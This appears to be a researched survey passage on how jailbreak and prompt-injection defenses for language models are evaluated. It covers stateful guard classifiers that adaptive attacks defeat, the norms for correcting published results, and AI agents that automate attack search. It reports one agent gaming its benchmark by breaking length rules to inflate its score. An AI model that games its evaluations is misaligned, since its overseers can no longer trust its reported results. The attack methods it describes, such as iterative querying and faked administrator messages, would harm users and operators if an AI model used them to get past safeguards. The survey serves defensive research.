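Grok's position seems to have changed. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security vendor F5, ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security, in line with FAR.AI. A later version of the ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, put Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. F5 tests common jailbreaks and prompt injections and does not specifically look for universal jailbreaks about weapons, so the higher rank is only a sign of improvement. But a customer who relied on the July results in December would be judging Grok by a model that SpaceXAI had already replaced.

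On December 1, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced an index that fills a gap in FAR.AI's leaderboard. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

### A defense that looks for repeated attempts

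Most guard classifiers in use today judge each query without considering earlier ones. An attacker can therefore send thousands of slightly different versions of a request and keep improving the ones that come closest to working. UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers worked this way.

In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a defense that looks for patterns across many queries, before companies had widely adopted it. An ordinary classifier makes a decision $C(x_t)$ from the current query $x_t$ alone. A stateful classifier also uses a record $S$ of what it has seen before, and updates the record after each query:

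$$C_s(x_t,\, S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1},\, x_t).$$

The tested version of the defense groups past queries by meaning. When a group reaches five queries, a language model judges whether a sample of them, taken together, looks like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that falls into the group. Researchers had proposed similar defenses for image classifiers, but text is harder because attackers can reword a request freely and many ordinary users ask similar questions.

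Sabolić and colleagues used 35 harmful requests and two existing automated attacks. The attacker had black-box access and learned only whether the system had blocked each query. The budget was 9,600 queries per request for PAIR and 250,000 for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AISI method. They then adapted both attacks to the defense:

| Attack | Success without the record | Success with the record | Success after adapting to the defense |
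|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

This paper, unlike many earlier ones on defenses, contains both the promising result and the adaptive attack that overturns it, so companies know about the weakness before they rely on the defense. Sabolić and colleagues also found that an attacker could make the system block harmless users.

The experiment differs from a real product in several ways. The classifier that checked single queries was a general-purpose OpenAI model following written instructions, whereas Anthropic trains its classifiers specifically for this task. An attack counted as successful if the harmful request got past the defense, whether or not a model would have answered it. In the main test of one adapted attack, the attacker knew the defense's exact grouping settings, which a company would normally keep secret.

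The defense also had no information about who sent each query. A real company could look for accounts that share a payment card or send an unusual number of blocked requests, and 250,000 queries would be hard to hide in a single account. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would have to obtain those accounts and keep them open. Sabolić and colleagues still consider stateful classifiers promising, despite their paper's less hopeful title.

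## How the field judges and corrects robustness claims

An outside test can overturn a robustness claim within a day, but the paper that introduced the defense stays in the conference proceedings. Someone who finds the paper years later may not learn that the defense failed.

### Corrections to broken defenses

Developers and outside researchers have corrected earlier claims in several ways:

| Claim | Correction | Who made it |
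|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Revised method with a more modest claim | One of its developers |
| Image defenses on RobustBench | Ranking by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found | The leaderboard's maintainers |
| Sabre | New versions of the code, and a separate paper on the breaks | Its developers, and Carlini |
| Circuit breakers | Separate papers with much higher attack success rates | Outside researchers |
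| JBShield | Separate paper with a stronger attack | Outside researchers |
| Meta-SecAlign | Revised paper that lists successful attacks | Its developers |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Results of the public demo, added to the original announcement | Anthropic |

None of these corrections is a retraction. Few of the cases would warrant one, because most of the original numbers were accurate for the tests that produced them. Sabre is the clearest exception, because an error in the evaluation code produced its main result. But when a refutation appears only as a separate paper, readers of the original have to know to look for it.

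Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have few ways to correct published claims. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no procedure for attaching a correction. They cannot make authors withdraw a paper after acceptance, and authors rarely do so voluntarily. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little research on what happens after someone criticizes a published paper.

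Critiques may get much less attention than the original work. For example, a critique of a well-known 2019 paper about why adversarial examples exist has 2% as many citations as the paper. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. These are selected cases, and researchers may cite a result without believing it. There seems to be no published study of how often researchers cite broken defenses or use them as baselines.

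Outdated baselines can make an honestly evaluated defense look bad. Suppose a defense's developers reported 70% robust accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 40%. A new defense that really achieves 50% is an improvement, but it looks worse if its developers compare it with the original 70%. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues therefore tell researchers to use the later, lower figure.

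The checklist also discourages researchers from citing the 2017 study of ten detectors to justify testing against an attacker who does not know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner, who wrote the study, regretted not making clear that they included this attacker only to show how weak some detectors were.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, in which a criticized paper's authors could take part in the review. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6, will present reproducibility studies alongside its other papers. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research must accept each study first. NeurIPS describes its new track for these studies as an experiment.

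Reproducibility studies would catch only some failed defenses. Someone who repeated the original static test of Meta-SecAlign could get the same low attack success rate without learning how well the defense resists adaptive attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" partly because a result can be reproducible while the conclusion drawn from it is misleading.

### The 2019 checklist

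Carlini and colleagues list the mistakes that can completely invalidate a robustness claim, including omitting a threat model, not testing against an adaptive attack, and not releasing the code and trained model. Not releasing the code and model slows outside testers. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

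The checklist also covers how to combine results from several attacks. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier still labels picture $x$ correctly after attack $a$ has altered it, and 0 if not. Researchers should report

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a} f(a(x)) \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)).$$

The first formula counts a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it, while the second gives the classifier's accuracy under the single most effective attack. If one attack fools the classifier on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the second formula gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The first gives 0%, which is correct because an attacker can choose a different attack for each picture.

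Another recommendation is to plot attack success against the size of the change an attacker is allowed to make, and to extend the curve until attacks succeed every time.

Carlini and colleagues call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, don't satisfy all of them. Carlini and colleagues also expected common mistakes to change after 2019 and planned to update the list.

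### Why language models are harder to test

Much of the checklist assumes that each input to a classifier has a correct answer and that the attacker is limited. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems researchers now study with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The problem is hard to specify because harmful answers have no formal definition and it is unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful paragraph gets harmful text but learns nothing new.

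Making language models robust is difficult because defenders need strong attacks to train and test against, and gradients are less useful for finding such attacks in text than in images. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks on language models than programs did.

Companies update their models and filters without announcing it, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems and be unable to repeat each other's experiments. Companies have good reason to block new attacks quickly, but unannounced updates make it hard to tell whether defenses in general are improving.

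Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers say whether a paper is meant to improve real-world security or scientific understanding. A paper about security can be valuable even if it cannot measure harm precisely, as long as the danger is clear. For papers about scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with exact rules, such as limits on how much an attacker can change an image's pixels. A similar rule for jailbreaks might let the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length.

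In their appendix, they consider the opposing view that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but reply that average attacks may have become less successful while the worst case has barely improved, and that the worst case matters more as models become more capable.

By October 2026, Anthropic's automated red-teaming was outperforming the people in its bounties on nearly every comparison, so finding strong attacks is less of an obstacle than it was. Automation has helped less with deciding what counts as harmful or keeping closed products unchanged between tests.

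### What peer review enforces

Reviewers have not reliably enforced even the simplest parts of this advice. Leading security conferences accepted the Sabre paper despite its impossible results and the JBShield paper despite its vague description of the adaptive attacks.

Authors seem to have learned that reviewers expect an adaptive attack, as the 2020 retest of image defenses showed. But although a reviewer can see at once whether a paper has a section on adaptive attacks, judging whether those attacks were any good may take days of work with the code.

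Reviewers seldom have that time. They are unpaid, have only a few weeks, and face a growing number of papers, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. *SoK* (2025) reviews defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model, often through its training data. It finds that the number of such defenses has risen notably since 2021, but that researchers have no common framework for evaluating them and report incomplete results.

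Nasr and colleagues write that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is worse than the testing of image defenses was a decade ago. Many researchers who propose a defense test it by replaying old jailbreaks or running a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to that defense.

A leaderboard such as RobustBench can enforce its rules more consistently because it runs the same strong attack on every model it ranks. Prompt injection has no equally simple test. Rando and colleagues think such a test would be hard to create, because the attacker can write anything and a realistic test needs a working agent with tools.

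### "Unbroken" or "costly to break"

Researchers also disagree about what a defense has to achieve. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defense works at all, and deliberately do not measure how hard it is to break. Many developers and evaluators consider a defense successful if it makes attacks harder or more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours experts need for an attack, FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars, and Google says that Chrome's layers make attacks difficult and costly.

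Nasr and colleagues take their standard from cryptography, where security can also depend on the attacker's costs. If the only way to break a cipher is to guess a key of $k$ bits, the attacker may need up to

$$2^k$$

guesses. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the defender almost nothing. Nobody has shown anything similar for the twelve defenses that they broke, some of which failed after a few dozen queries.

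A measured cost is also only the cost of the cheapest attack anyone has tried. It can fall suddenly when someone finds a better attack, as human testers did with circuit breakers. Attackers can also share the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 users evenly split a cost of $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the best-defended models, each would pay $14.20.

On the other side, the strict standard cannot distinguish between systems that all fail. By that standard, a model that an expert breaks in 10 minutes is no better than one that takes seven hours. The difference could matter a great deal to someone without an expert's skills. It also matters to attackers who want money. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $V$, it is worth attempting only when

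$$pV > C.$$

A fraud that would bring in $500 and works half the time is worth attempting at a cost of $100, but not at $300.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field judges defenses too strictly compared with attacks. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense is expected to work on many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system less useful. Zhang suggests that this discourages defense research, and that companies keep many working defenses secret, so the published record makes defense look weaker than it is.

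Zhang measured the imbalance by classifying the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 for papers from security conferences and journals, but only 1.12 to 1 for papers from AI venues. These counts depend heavily on which topics the reviews covered. They also include attacks on privacy and other targets, so they don't measure how often researchers break published defenses. Zhang acknowledges the possible reply that a young field needs to understand its weaknesses first.

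Much of the disagreement disappears when a claim is specific. The strict standard suits a claim that a defense prevents an attack, especially when one success does irreversible damage or attackers can download the model and work on it for as long as they like. By this standard, an agent that can send a company's money anywhere needs a control that attackers cannot bypass through persuasion.

The cost of a successful attack is a fair measure of robustness for a monitored online service where each attack does limited harm and the company can close accounts and fix weaknesses. Anyone making a claim based on cost should state who attacked the system, with which tools, and when. They should also state how long a successful attack keeps working, because sharing a jailbreak helps attackers much less if the company blocks it the next day. The estimate needs regular updates, since better attacks and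 cheaper computing can both lower the cost.

Nasr and colleagues call filters a useful but limited part of a broader defense, and they would like to see research on how few resources attackers would need to achieve the same results. Both sides could use a version of the 2019 checklist's curve that plots attack success against queries, hours or dollars instead of changes to pixels. It would show how much protection remains at a given budget and whether that protection eventually disappears.

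### AI agents that design the attacks

Strong adaptive attacks used to depend on a small number of specialists. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well AI agents can break defenses for image classifiers. It contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a course on testing robustness. The best agents in 2025 broke 75% of the simplified defenses but only 21% of the real ones.

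In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents the more general task of writing programs that search for attacks, rather than writing the attacks themselves. Other people could then run these programs on any model whose internals they could see. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's coding tool. It started with 33 published search programs and their scores, then repeatedly proposed a new program, tested it with a fixed amount of computing, and used the result to plan the next.

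In one experiment, the agent developed its programs on three small models, with the sole goal of making them output random strings of text. The researchers then ran the best program on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, which the agent had not used during development. The program made the model output one chosen word on all 50 harmless requests. The best earlier program succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning.

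Nasr and colleagues had already reached a 96% attack success rate against the same model, in a different test and without seeing its internals. The new result is therefore less informative about Meta-SecAlign than about the labor needed to test it, since an agent did most of the work that specialists used to do.

The second target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a guard classifier that OpenAI released for anyone to download. On 40 requests about weapons the agent had not seen during development, its best program got past the classifier 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published one. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent's program and at most 10% for published ones. The change in both figures shows that even a white-box success rate depends on the details of the test.

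The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only one published program instead of 33, its best result was much worse. In one run, after it had found no more real improvements, it began to cheat, for example by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. Its score improved, but its attacks did not work better on new requests. Anyone who uses an agent as a tester therefore has to keep some test cases hidden from it.

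Panfilov and colleagues argue that nobody should believe a robustness claim unless the defense has withstood this kind of automated attack. That is a reasonable minimum for models with downloadable weights, because developers can run the attack themselves before they publish. Outsiders cannot run it on a closed product, because it requires access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers not to treat withstanding automated attacks as the goal, because a defense that does so can still fail against a human attacker.

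### What adaptation adds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), introduces a benchmark that separates the effect of adapting from the effect of trying again. It contains 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. For example, the defender might review a scientific paper while the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps a memory of what happened in each, while the defender starts every round with no memory of the earlier ones.

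Three models played both roles, with five contests for each scenario and pair of models, or 945 in total:

| Defending model | Attack success in round 1 | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first round would have revealed almost nothing wrong with any of them. Success rates were still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures are not an upper limit.

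More attempts alone do not explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, all attackers had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

When Jain and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the attacks worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally succeeded against, but only 12% of the time on the other two models. Attacks collected on one model are therefore a weak test of another.

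A defense can help even against an attacker who adapts. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph in which they told the defender to distrust later text that contradicted the main document, attack success across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. The benefit varied widely across scenarios. In the two where attackers invented an authority, for example by faking a message from a game's administrator, their wins fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

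The results also depend on the scoring rule. In the revised version of the paper by Jain and colleagues, 108 of the 945 contests count as successes under the main rule. Under a broader rule, which also counts forbidden text inside a refusal, 152 do. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate of the three models under the main rule, but under the broader rule its rate is 15.2% and GPT-5.4 has the lowest, at 10.8%. An earlier abstract gave success rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, slightly higher than the revised figures in the table.
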